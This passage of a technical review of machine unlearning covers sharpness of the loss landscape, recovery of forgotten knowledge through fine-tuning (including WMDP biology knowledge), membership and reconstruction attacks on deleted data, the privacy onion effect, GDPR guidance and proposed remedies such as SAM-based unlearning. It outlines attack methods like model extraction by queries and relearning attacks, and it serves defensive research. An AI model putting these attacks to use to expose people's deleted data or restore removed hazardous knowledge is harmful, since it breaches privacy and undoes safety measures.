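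They also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss. The table shows how often each model answered WMDP's biology questions incorrectly before and after fine-tuning on some of the forgotten texts. Random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time.

| Method | No attack | 20 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 74% | 57% | 37% | 37% |
| With SAM | 74% | 70% | 45% | 59% |
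| With random noise in the weights | 74% | 65% | 41% | 42% |
| With a curvature penalty | 75% | 62% | 43% | 52% |
| With a gradient penalty | 73% | 61% | 43% | 43% |
| With averaged weights | 74% | 69% | 40% | 43% |

All five smoothed versions had flatter plots and recovered more slowly. SAM helped most, but 60 texts still brought back much of the knowledge. A flat region around the unlearned model therefore doesn't rule out a low-loss point a little further away. Xiao and colleagues also found a flat plateau next to a sharp minimum in image classifiers that had unlearned a class.

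The link between smoothness and resistance is plausible but not fully established. The plots include no numerical measure of sharpness, so we can't check whether the flattest model was also the most resistant. Smoothing might also help by moving the weights further from the original model, which Siddiqui and colleagues linked to resistance in image classifiers. The plots show only the forget and retain sets, so we can't use them to determine whether forgotten text is sharper than held-out text.

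Adversarial prompts restored much of the forgotten knowledge in the plain NPO model, but not in the versions trained with SAM or random noise to smooth the weights. Flatness in the weights and robustness to changed inputs can therefore occur together, though a prompt optimised by an attacker is very different from random word swaps.

### Does unlearning flatten or sharpen the weight landscape?

Xu and colleagues conclude that repeated unlearning flattens the loss landscape. They ran 100 unlearning requests in a row on Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, and measured the Fisher information, here the average squared gradient for each weight. After gradient ascent, these values shifted downwards. Fine-tuning on the forgotten texts largely reversed the shift with moderate learning rates, but not with a high one.

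The retain set flattened similarly, and the whole model had broken down. At a moderate learning rate, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set, before fine-tuning restored both. After a single request, the Fisher values changed only slightly. The flattening is therefore better read as a sign of model collapse than of successful unlearning.

TRIAGE measures changes around a forgotten concept in a more targeted way. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate the Fisher information $F$ and the diagonal of the Hessian on three collections of text: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text. For each collection, they compare the values before and after unlearning:

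$$\text{shift}=\frac{\|F_{\text{before}}-F_{\text{after}}\|}{\|F_{\text{before}}\|}\times100\%,$$

and do the same for the Hessian. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. ATU is an unlearning method that had almost no effect on this model.

| Method | Fisher shift: forget set | Related text | General text | Curvature shift: forget set | Related text | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
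| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 26.7% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 26.7% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 35.2% |

The curvature shift is above 20% even when little has changed, so only the excess over that level is informative. RMU and NPO changed the landscape around the forgotten material, but they changed it almost as much, or more, around related material. Of 12 methods, Ataee and Triantafillou classed only RMU's changes as concentrated on the forget set for this model.

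The formula can't show whether the landscape became flatter or sharper. If a weight's curvature is 10, a fall to 5 and a rise to 15 both count as a 50% shift. A large shift isn't evidence of removal either. Across 11 unlearned models, those with larger Fisher shifts on the forget set tended to recover more when fine-tuned, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation is expected, because three of the models had hardly forgotten anything and so had little to recover.

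The TRIAGE results also match those of *REMIND* poorly. On MUSE-News, TRIAGE found almost no change in the weight landscape, but REMIND's classifier did well. On MUSE-Books, the weight landscape changed clearly for some methods, including NPO, but the classifier was barely better than chance. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models, but it suggests that a flat input landscape and a changed weight landscape are not simply two measurements of the same effect.

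### Which results really conflict?

A model's loss on forgotten text can be flat with respect to the input but sharp with respect to the weights. Suppose a model computes a score $s$ from a text and multiplies it by a weight $g$ to get the logit of the correct answer. Unlearning has reduced $g$ to 0.01 for the forgotten text but left the score at 5. The unseen text has a score of 0.05 and uses a different weight, which is still 1. Both logits are 0.05, so both losses are 0.67.

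| | Forgotten text | Unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Loss after word changes that move $s$ by 1 either way | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.30 to 1.28 |
| Loss after increasing $g$ by 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Changing words barely affects the loss on the forgotten text, because the small weight suppresses any change in the score, but changing the weight restores the answer almost completely. On the unseen text, changing words has a large effect and changing the weight has little. So the flatness in *REMIND* and the sharp minima that Xiao and colleagues found in image classifiers could both occur in the same model, although no experiment here has tested this.

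The input-curvature results for images and text are harder to compare. Training images are flatter than unseen ones, while retained text is sharp, but this could be because the experiments differ in the size of the input changes and the length of training. Repeating the word-replacement test with much smaller changes, for example to the embeddings, would show whether the disagreement remains.

The closest thing to a real conflict is that Fan and colleagues saw a sharp surface after unlearning, while Xu and colleagues saw a flattened one. Both groups varied the weights of language models and computed the loss on forgotten text. But Fan's group ran NPO once and plotted the loss along random directions, while Xu's group ran gradient ascent up to 100 times and measured squared gradients. Measuring signed slope and curvature on the same unlearned models, for both forgotten and held-out text, would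 settle whether the findings disagree.

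## How large is the privacy risk, and for whom?

The harm from membership inference depends on what the people in the training data have in common. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with one disease, perhaps to find the right dose of a drug. Anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease.

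Unlearning a record can reveal more about a person than leaving it in the model. Suppose a hospital has a model trained on patients with one illness, and it uses a fast unlearning method to remove a woman's record at her request. An insurer with a copy of her record tests the model and finds that it trained on the record and later unlearned it. The insurer now knows about her illness and that she wanted her data removed. Class-wise unlearning can reveal a person's whole connection to an organisation. If each class in an office's face-recognition system is one employee, a forgotten class points to someone who has probably left.

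### From attack scores to risk

A positive result is more likely to be correct if the attacker already suspected that the person's data had been unlearned. The table shows how much more likely for three results from Xiao and colleagues. Their fine-tuning attack flagged about 94% of forgotten classes and 3% of unseen ones after random relabelling on CIFAR-20. When single images were unlearned by gradient ascent, it flagged 44% of the forgotten images on CIFAR-20 and 15.6% on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 10%.

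| Suspicion before the attack | After a positive result: class, CIFAR-20 | Single image, CIFAR-20 | Single image, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 79% | 33% | 15% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 61% |

An attacker who works through a long list of names would mostly get false alarms, but an insurer that already has reason to suspect one patient could become fairly sure if the hospital's unlearning method leaks as much as the worst ones here. The attack results in this section all come from models that researchers trained themselves, mostly on small public data sets, so they show what is possible under laboratory conditions.

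### What the attacker needs to have

| Access | How the attacker can test for deleted data | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the unlearned model | Fine-tune it and see how fast it relearns | People who asked for deletion |
| Answers from the unlearned model | Judge its confidence, or copy it and fine-tune the copy | People who asked for deletion |
| Answers from the old and new models | Compare the two answers | Everyone in the training data |
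| Answers from both models, and some control over what the owner deletes | Choose deletions that expose someone else | People who did not ask for deletion |

Only fine-tuning the model or a copy of it exploits the sharp minimum that unlearning leaves behind. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can fine-tune it directly. Many companies instead offer their models through an *API*, an interface that returns answers and keeps the weights private.

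Xiao and colleagues got around this by copying the model through data-free model extraction, in which one network generates artificial images, the target model classifies them, and a second network learns to give the same answers. This took 20 million queries for CIFAR-20 and 30 million for CIFAR-100. They then ran the class-wise Reminiscence Attack on the copy. The next table compares the balanced accuracy of the attack on the copy with that of the direct attack and that of the better of two older attacks, LiRA and MIA-UP, which need only the model's answers.

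| Unlearning method | CIFAR-20: older attack | Copy | Weights | CIFAR-100: older attack | Copy | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 59.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 63.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 58.5 | 60.2 |
| Random relabelling | 61.4 | 82.5 | 95.5 | 69.0 | 76.3 | 82.5 |
| Influence update | 69.0 | 77.5 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 89.2 |

Xiao and colleagues describe the attack on a copy of the model as nearly matching the direct attack, but it scores 2 to 13 points lower. For an attacker, the comparison with older attacks is more useful. The attack on the copy clearly beat them against fine-tuning and random relabelling, but was barely better against gradient ascent on CIFAR-20. On CIFAR-100, the older attacks did better against both gradient ascent and the influence update, and they didn't need the 30 million queries used to copy the model. However,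 the older attacks had every image of the class, while the Reminiscence Attack used only a fraction of them.

The twenty million queries are probably a bigger obstacle than the computation, which took about two and a half hours for CIFAR-20. They amount to 400 for every training image in that data set and would take more than two days at 100 queries a second. A company that limits or monitors its customers' use would have a good chance of noticing them.

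No version of the single-image attack works on a copied model, so an attacker is left with ordinary LiRA, which did little better than chance on CIFAR-10. The sharp minimum therefore adds no demonstrated risk for a single person whose data was used to train a model behind an API.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

An attacker who can query the model before and after a deletion doesn't need to know anything about its loss landscape to identify the deleted record. Suppose the old model assigned a probability of 0.97 to the correct diagnosis for a patient's record, and the new model assigns it 0.80. For a record that neither model trained on, both assign 0.80. The new model gives the same probability for both records, as it should, but the attacker can tell from the drop which one the hospital deleted.

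Chen and colleagues were the first to build a membership attack on this idea. They trained shadow models, deleted records from the training data one at a time and retrained from scratch after each deletion. They then trained a classifier to recognize the pairs of outputs typical of deleted records. The target models in the main test were also retrained from scratch, so no trace of the deleted record remained in the new model.

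The attack still reached an AUC of 0.882 on a decision tree trained on census records, while an ordinary membership attack on the old model was at chance, with 0.497. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.630 for the ordinary attack. That network was badly overfitted, with 94% accuracy on training images and 48% on test images. On handwritten digits, where the model had hardly overfitted, the attack barely beat chance.

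A better unlearning method can't solve this problem, because successful unlearning itself changes the model's answers. Deleting many records together helps somewhat. When Chen and colleagues removed 0.2% of the training records at once from a logistic regression model, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.842. The attacker also needs the old model's answer for the record, so they must have queried the model before the deletion or kept a copy of it, which is easy if the developer once published the weights.

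Chen and colleagues also found that their attack nearly stopped working when the models returned only the predicted label. Later attacks work even with only the label. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks under the same conditions, again with full retraining. The table gives each attack's accuracy in percent.

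| Attack | Chest X-rays | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model only, with probabilities | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, with probabilities | 56.7 | 66.3 | 60.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, labels only | 50.2 | 52.8 | 50.2 |
| Best later attack, labels only | 81.3 | 68.0 | 93.7 |

The later attack, from 2022, uses adversarial examples, which are images changed just enough to flip the predicted label. Deleting an image can change how easily its label flips, even if the label stays the same, so hiding the probabilities is poor protection. Anyone who sees the probabilities can also read off the labels, so the weaker results in the second row come from the attack's design, not a lack of information.

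These figures are all for image classifiers. Qian and colleagues also ran the 2021 attack on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They report that the attack still performed well, but they show this result only in a chart.

Their benchmark also includes attacks that try to reconstruct the deleted data, so the attacker doesn't need to have the record already. One attack, which used only the probabilities from the old and new models, reconstructed deleted chest X-rays with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match up to overall brightness. A baseline that ignored the new model reached 0.61. Chest X-rays look broadly alike, so a high similarity doesn't prove that a reconstruction would identify the patient, but reconstruction is potentially a much more serious leak than membership.

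### People who did not ask for deletion

Deleting one person's data can also affect other people's privacy. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used the LiRA attack on 200,000 small CIFAR-10 models to rank the training images by how easily an attacker could tell they had been used for training. They removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the other 45,000 and repeated the attack.

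At a false positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA originally found 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that stayed. After the others were removed, it found 0.6% of those 45,000, so exposure isn't a fixed property of each image. The smaller size of the training set wasn't the cause, because removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed ones, had no such effect.

If these rates held for a training set of 50,000 people, the attacker could identify about 750 of them at first. If the 5,000 most exposed people then had their data removed, the attacker could identify about 270 of the remaining 45,000, up from 45 before the removal. Fewer people would be exposed overall, but at least 225 of those 270 would be newly exposed without having requested removal.

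Carlini and colleagues think that an unusual example, such as an odd picture of an aeroplane, stands out less if the training set has a few similar ones, so removing those makes it stand out more. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%. The effect was small for randomly chosen targets, even with 25 images removed for each. An attacker could in principle expose a particular person by requesting the right deletions, but could only request deletion of data they have a right to delete.

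Comparing two versions of a model can make things worse for the people who stay. When Chen and colleagues deleted a single record, the comparison identified the remaining records with an AUC below 0.6. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, studied a larger deletion, in which the attacker has 5% of the training data removed and then queries both models. For each image they computed

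$$\Delta = p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}},$$

the change in the probability of the correct label. A model that has memorised an image tends to stay confident about it after retraining, while its confidence in an unseen image shifts more. The attack learns the typical spread of $\Delta$ for both groups from shadow models, then chooses the more likely group for each image.

| Balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (photographed house numbers) |
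|---|---|---|
| Old model only | 82–84% | 69–70% |
| New model only | 83–86% | 70% |
| Both models | 91–94% | 82% |

Most of the exposure on CIFAR-10 existed before unlearning, because these models fitted every training image but were only 81–83% accurate on validation images. The second model added about eight points on CIFAR-10 and twelve on SVHN. The attack was weaker with approximate unlearning.

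It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from the deletion. Two networks trained on exactly the same data will usually disagree more about images they never saw than about images they memorised, so any second model might help the attacker. One of the retrained CIFAR-10 models also lost 14 points of validation accuracy after just 5% of the data was removed, which suggests the retraining went badly and exaggerated the shifts on unseen images. Retraining on the full data set would be a good control. Xue and colleagues could stop the attack by training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence, but this cut the models' accuracy by 33–43%.

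*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* combines the two kinds of target in a three-way attack, which sorts images into forgotten, retained and never seen. A small neural network classifies each image using the probability of its correct label before and after unlearning. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. With a ResNet-18 and five unlearning methods, the attack was right 57–63% of the time on CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10), 74–82% on CIFAR-100 and 83–96% on TinyImageNet. It was usually least reliable on forgotten images, which can be hard to tell from retained ones if their probabilities hardly change.

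The same paper reports that retained data become easier to identify after unlearning. An older attack that uses one model at a time flagged 80% of retained CIFAR-10 images as members before retraining and more than 90% afterwards. The paper doesn't give the false positive rate for this comparison. If the attack also flagged more unseen images after retraining, the rise would not show a loss of privacy. Carlini and colleagues' measurements are more convincing on this point because they hold the false positive rate fixed.

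### What the law asks for

The GDPR's right to deletion, in Article 17, requires erasure of personal data "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds, such as when someone withdraws their consent. It has exceptions, including for legal obligations and some scientific research. The article doesn't mention trained models, so its effect on a model depends on whether the model itself still counts as personal data.

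The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, took up this question in its Opinion 28/2024. The board considers that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and leaves the decision in each case to the national authorities. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
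- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant too.

Both conditions depend on the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. According to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*, these means include membership inference. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model meets both conditions would have a good argument that a deletion request doesn't extend to the model.

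The EDPB doesn't set a numerical threshold for "insignificant", and one can't easily be derived from the unlearning experiments, because an average attack score can be low even when a few people are at high risk. Whether an attack counts as reasonably likely also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Fine-tuning a published model for 75 steps takes little compute, so an authority could well expect the developer to have tested for it. It is harder to call 20 million queries to a company's API reasonably likely. A developer might also have to repeat the assessment after each large round of deletions, because the onion effect can expose people who appeared safe in an earlier test.

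## Can unlearning remove the difference?

Retraining removes the difference between forgotten and held-out data, but it requires the computation that approximate unlearning is meant to avoid. A method that uses less computation has to deal with the nearby minimum as well as raise the loss on the forgotten data. Researchers have tried to do this by scrambling hidden features, by controlling sharpness during unlearning, and by adding enough noise to prove a guarantee.

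### Scrambling the features, then retraining briefly

Xiao and colleagues give two explanations for the leak: forgotten classes stay clustered in the hidden layers, and unlearning stops before the model has converged on the retained data. They based their remedy, Orthogonal Unlearning and Replay, on these explanations.

The first phase trains only on the forget set. For each forgotten image $x$ and each of three hidden layers $l$, it compares the current features $F_l(x;\theta)$ with the original model's features $F_l(x;\theta^0)$ and minimises

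$$L_{\text{orth}}=\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left[F_l(x;\theta)^\top F_l(x;\theta^0)\right]^2 .$$

This loss is zero when every new feature vector is perpendicular to the old one. The phase does not use the retain set, so it reduces accuracy on that set, but it stops early if any weights move too far. The second phase, replay, trains the model on the retain set alone, with the same sparsity penalty as sparse fine-tuning. On a ResNet18, each phase lasts eight epochs.

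Xiao and colleagues describe the first phase as minimising cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Their equation also depends on the vectors' lengths, so the loss also falls if the features shrink. Their algorithm listing gives a different loss, the squared distance $\|F_l(x;\theta)-F_l(x;\theta^0)\|^2$. This starts at zero with a zero gradient, so minimising it would leave the features unchanged and the first phase would do nothing. The method would then consist only of replay, which is roughly sparse fine-tuning. The reported results are better than those of sparse fine-tuning, so the listing is probably wrong. Anyone reproducing the method should check the published code.

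The next table gives the highest balanced accuracy that any of three attacks (LiRA, MIA-UP and the Reminiscence Attack) reached in each test. The third column shows the existing method that did best by the same measure.

| Unlearned data | Retrained | Best existing method | Orthogonal Unlearning and Replay | Time, as a share of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-20 class | 52.3% | 63.3% (sparse fine-tuning) | 52.5% | 4% |
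| One CIFAR-100 class | 50.1% | 60.2% (gradient ascent) | 54.7% | 3% |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 images | 50.6% | 50.7% (fine-tuning) | 50.7% | 4% |
| 10% of CIFAR-20 images | 51.4% | 53.2% (RUM) | 53.8% | 8% |

The Reminiscence Attack reached at most 52.3% on classes and 53.8% on individual images. The highest figure, 54.7%, came from MIA-UP, the only one of the three attacks that applies the owner's unlearning method to shadow models.

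The new method clearly outperforms the others at unlearning whole classes. For individual images, it leaks at least as much as the best existing method in both tests. Its advantage there is accuracy on CIFAR-20, where it classified 67.9% of test images correctly, compared with 64.9% for RUM and 69.2% for retraining.

The class-wise figures also don't rule out a moderate leak. On CIFAR-20, the Reminiscence Attack found 12.5% of the forgotten classes at a false positive rate of 10%. If the test had 16 forgotten classes, as the published rates suggest, the attack found two, and the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate is about 2% to 38%.

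### Which part of the method does the work?

The ablations, which use only the Reminiscence Attack, suggest that the orthogonal loss is not the main reason for the improvement on classes. Removing the sparsity penalty raised the attack's accuracy by about 35 points, which would put it above 85%. Sparse fine-tuning, which has the penalty but no orthogonal loss, had already lowered the accuracy to 63%. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the orthogonal loss with random relabelling and kept the replay phase, the attack's accuracy rose by only 3 to 6 points.

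Separating the phases matters more. A version that scrambled the features and preserved accuracy at the same time left the attack 95.5% accurate. For individual images, most of the effect came from the separate replay phase and little from the sparsity penalty, as the incomplete-convergence explanation would predict.

Xiao and colleagues also used the Reminiscence Attack to choose the layers and the number of epochs. The method's low scores against that attack therefore partly reflect this tuning, and a different attack would be a fairer test. The last-layer attack of Dehghani and colleagues is one candidate, since it needs no images and could show whether a class can still be recovered from the scrambled features.

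The remedy also worked on the image generator that had to forget a face. Its pictures had a similarity of 0.16 to the forgotten person, close to the retrained model's 0.13, and the attack needed 75 steps to recover the face, compared with 65 for the retrained model. Similarity to the person the model was meant to retain was 0.68, lower than the retrained model's 0.76. Freezing some of the weights, as SalUn does, raised this to 0.74 but also increased similarity to the forgotten person to 0.26.

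### Unlearning with SAM

Tang and Khanna replace the ordinary gradient steps in NegGrad with SAM steps. NegGrad lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. Earlier theoretical work found that SAM keeps a network from memorising noise in its training images. Tang and Khanna prove for a two-layer network that, during unlearning, SAM does this only for the retained images. SAM's uphill step switches off neurons that respond to a retained image's noise, but gradient ascent reverses the sign for forgotten images, so the neurons that respond to their noise stay on.

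In this theory, SAM learns faster from the retained images. It can therefore preserve accuracy with a smaller weight on the retain-set loss, which leaves more room for forgetting.

In the experiments, however, ordinary gradient steps often reached lower accuracy on the forget set than SAM did. This led to Sharp MinMax, which splits the weights into two groups. One group trains with SAM on the retain set. The other uses *sharpness maximisation* on the forget set, with the objective

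$$\min_{w}\; g(w)-\Big[\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} g(w+\varepsilon)-g(w)\Big].$$

Here $g$ has to be low when the model has forgotten, and in the algorithm listing it is the forget-set loss with its sign reversed, up to a constant. Substituting $g=-L_f$ turns the objective into

$$\min_{w}\; -2L_f(w)+\min_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L_f(w+\varepsilon).$$

Taken literally, this favours a model whose loss on the forgotten data is high at its current weights but low a short distance away, which is the pattern the Reminiscence Attack exploits. Fan and colleagues did the opposite with language models, using SAM to keep the loss on the forgotten data high at all nearby weights.

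The description of the split is inconsistent too. In the text, the forgetting group contains the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set (about 30% for CIFAR-100 and 5% for ImageNet), but the code listing selects the weights with the smallest gradients.

### A score that rewards forgetting too much

Tang and Khanna judge unlearning mainly by a "tug-of-war" score, which compares the unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's on the retain, forget and test sets, then multiplies the three results. Sharp MinMax scores highest on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With SAM, it averaged 91 out of 100 on CIFAR-100, compared with 84 for NegGrad with SAM.

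Earlier versions of the score penalised any distance from the retrained model. This version counts lower accuracy on the forget set as better, even when it falls below the retrained model's. Judging by the published numbers, the retrained model correctly classified about 57% of the images in the forget set with medium memorisation scores. One variant of Sharp MinMax correctly classified 43% and scored 96. It would have scored 71 if the score used absolute differences, as earlier versions did. Some scores for a vision transformer are above 100.

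A model that does 15 points worse on forgotten images than a retrained one has forgotten too much, which makes those images stand out.

The same paper also measures how far the unlearned models' outputs are from those of retrained models, using the distribution of outputs over several runs, which is a comparison better suited to privacy. For models originally trained with ordinary gradient descent, switching NegGrad to SAM reduced the average distance from 0.097 to 0.083, but most of the reduction came from the retain and test sets. On the forget set, SAM made the models behave less like retrained ones on the images that were hardest to unlearn. The distance rose from 0.129 to 0.138 for highly memorised images and from 0.122 to 0.159 for the medium group, while it fell from 0.028 to 0.016 for the least memorised images.

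### What the membership results measure

Tang and Khanna also report that SAM improves privacy after unlearning, based on a measure they call "MIA correctness". They train a classifier to separate the retain set from the test set using the unlearned model's output probabilities, then apply it to the forget set. They treat lower correctness as better.

The numbers seem to measure the same thing as accuracy on the forget set. The table shows some of the results for the most memorised CIFAR-100 images.

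| Model | MIA correctness | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse fine-tuning | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| Random relabelling | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| SalUn | 83.4% | 16.6% |
| SCRUB | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| SCRUB with SAM, on a model originally trained with SAM | 14.4% | 85.6% |

Each row adds up to 100%. The same is true, to within one image in 3,000, for 95 of the 96 results for these four methods with and without SAM. The totals would be 100% if the classifier labelled an image a member whenever the model classified it correctly, and "correctness" were the share of forgotten images that the classifier labelled non-members. The NegGrad results follow the pattern less closely, with differences of up to nine points.

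If so, a lower MIA correctness is not better. The published scores imply that a model retrained without the most memorised images classifies only about 3% of them correctly. Its MIA correctness would be about 97%, the worst value in the table if lower were better. The lowest score, supposedly the best, belongs to a model that still classifies 86% of these images correctly, so it has hardly forgotten them.

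A value close to 50%, given as good in the implementation details, is not a sensible target either, because the retrained model's value depends on the forget set. It is about 97% for highly memorised images, 43% for the medium group and almost zero for the least memorised, which a retrained model gets right anyway. The measure can show how far a method's accuracy is from the retrained model's, which is already clear from the paper's accuracy figures, but not whether an attacker could tell forgotten images from held-out ones. The paper also doesn't report the measure for Sharp MinMax.

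### Does SAM slow relearning?

Tang and Khanna tested relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned models on the whole forget set for one epoch. The table shows the rise in forget-set accuracy, in percentage points, at the lowest of three learning rates, averaged over the three forget sets.

| Unlearning method | Originally trained with SGD: unlearned without SAM | With SAM | Originally trained with SAM: unlearned without SAM | With SAM |
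|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 8.6 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Sharp MinMax | 13.1 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Random relabelling | 7.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Using SAM during unlearning reduced recovery in 17 of 18 comparisons across all three learning rates. For NegGrad, the benefit is small and may arise because the SAM version forgot less and so started with higher accuracy on the forget set. The result for Sharp MinMax is more convincing because the SAM version started with lower accuracy on the forget set and still recovered less, although it only matched NegGrad.

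Using SAM for the original training had the opposite effect, with those models recovering more of the forgotten data in 17 of 18 comparisons. This test did not include a retrained model, so it is unclear how much of any rise is ordinary learning. Using SAM during unlearning roughly doubled the time it took, although a faster variant added only 14% to NegGrad's time.

### Why SAM training can leak more

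Kim and colleagues found that training with SAM made membership inference easier on CIFAR-100 and three other data sets, using models that had not unlearned anything. Sharp MinMax takes its idea of sharpness maximisation from this work, and Rajiv Khanna co-wrote both papers. The table compares LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over ten tests.

| Data | LiRA, SGD | LiRA, SAM | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM |
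|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Texas-100 (hospital records) | 6.9% | 8.2% | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 1.4% | 1.6% | 76.5% | 77.4% |

Simpler attacks were also mostly more accurate against SAM than against SGD. On a collection of eye scans, an attack based on a confidence threshold was 77.1% accurate against SAM and 73.4% against SGD. In only two results, both on the hospital records, were the attacks slightly more accurate against SGD.

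The explanation is that SGD models make extremely confident predictions on more unseen examples than SAM models do, and an attacker mistakes these examples for training data. Both optimisers make a model confident about its training examples, but SAM reduces how much the model's confidence varies on unseen ones, so the attacker makes fewer of these mistakes.

Kim and colleagues prove this for a linear model with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights $\theta$ fit the training data perfectly. They model SGD as choosing the set with the smallest $\theta^\top\theta$, and SAM as minimising

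$$\theta^\top(I+\eta\Sigma)\,\theta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs and also the Hessian of the expected loss. The extra term penalises weights in directions of high curvature. The output on an unseen example has variance $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$, so the same penalty makes these outputs less variable. The outputs on training examples stay fixed, because both solutions fit them exactly.

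Suppose the outputs on unseen examples are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker flags any example with an output above 2 or below −2 as a member. The attacker then wrongly flags about 4.6% of unseen examples. If SAM lowers the standard deviation to 0.9, that rate falls to 2.6%, while the attacker catches as many members as before. The proof covers only a small penalty $\eta$ and needs a further assumption about the data, so it supports the explanation but does not establish it for deep networks.

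Memorisation may add to the effect. On CIFAR-100, training with SAM gave more images mid-range memorisation scores. Many of these images were unusual but genuine examples of their class, such as a tiger in water or a close-up of a tiger's head. Learning them helped the model classify unusual test images, which accounts for most of SAM's gain in accuracy. But it also makes the model depend more on individual training examples.

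These findings don't directly conflict with Tang and Khanna's, which mostly concern accuracy after unlearning rather than how exposed the training data are in an ordinary model. If anything, models originally trained with SAM relearn faster, which fits the idea that they memorise more. SAM could still help as an unlearning step, but testing this would require running LiRA or U-LiRA on unlearned models, with held-out data and a retrained model for comparison. The test should also include the retained data, since SAM trains on them during unlearning and might make them easier to identify.

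### Stopping when the model has forgotten enough

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, combine SAM with an explicit stopping rule for language models. Instead of balancing two losses with a fixed weight, they solve

$$\min_\theta L_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_f(\theta)\ge\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a target for the loss on the forget set. A multiplier $\lambda$ controls the pressure to forget and changes at each step:

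$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\mu(\alpha-L_f)\big),$$

where $\mu$ sets how fast it reacts. Suppose the target is 4, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. If the forget-set loss is 3, $\lambda$ rises to 0.5. If the loss then reaches 4.5 and stays there, $\lambda$ falls by 0.25 at each step and is back to zero after two. From then on, the model trains only on the retain set, unless the loss drops below 4 again.

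SAUL uses SAM for both losses. It evaluates the retain-set loss at the nearby weights where that loss is highest, and the forget-set loss at the nearby weights where that loss is lowest. The retain-set loss therefore has to be low, and the forget-set loss high, throughout a small neighbourhood of the model's weights. This should rule out a point very close by where the forget-set loss is low.

The stopping rule contributed more than SAM did. On TOFU, when the model had to forget 1% of the authors, the full method scored 72.8 on questions about other authors and general facts. The score was 66.0 without SAM and 57.3 without the stopping rule. It was 61.2 without either, so SAM helped only in combination with the stopping rule.

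Choi and colleagues also used PrivLeak to measure privacy on MUSE-Books, where a model has to forget the Harry Potter books. A score of zero means the model matches a retrained one, and a negative score means the forgotten text still looks like training data.

| Model | PrivLeak | Knowledge of retained text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 0 | 74.5 |
| Sharp MinMax, without splitting the weights | −33.5 | 39.8 |
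| SAM method of Fan and colleagues | −2.1 | 39.0 |
| SAUL | −16.7 | 48.3 |

SAUL reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. The unlearned model's knowledge score on the forgotten books fell to 0.8, far below the retrained model's 28.9, so by this measure it had forgotten much more than necessary. Yet a membership attack still detected signs that it had been trained on those books. Raising the forget-set loss further is therefore not a reliable way to eliminate the leak.

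The method of Fan and colleagues came much closer to zero, but the model lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Choi and colleagues did not tune every method to the same level of forgetting on this benchmark. They caution that stability under small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

A model can also meet a target for the average loss while its losses on individual examples are wrong, because those that are too high offset those that are too low. A suitable target depends on the data and the model, and finding one that matches retraining would normally require a retrained model.

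### What a formal guarantee would cover

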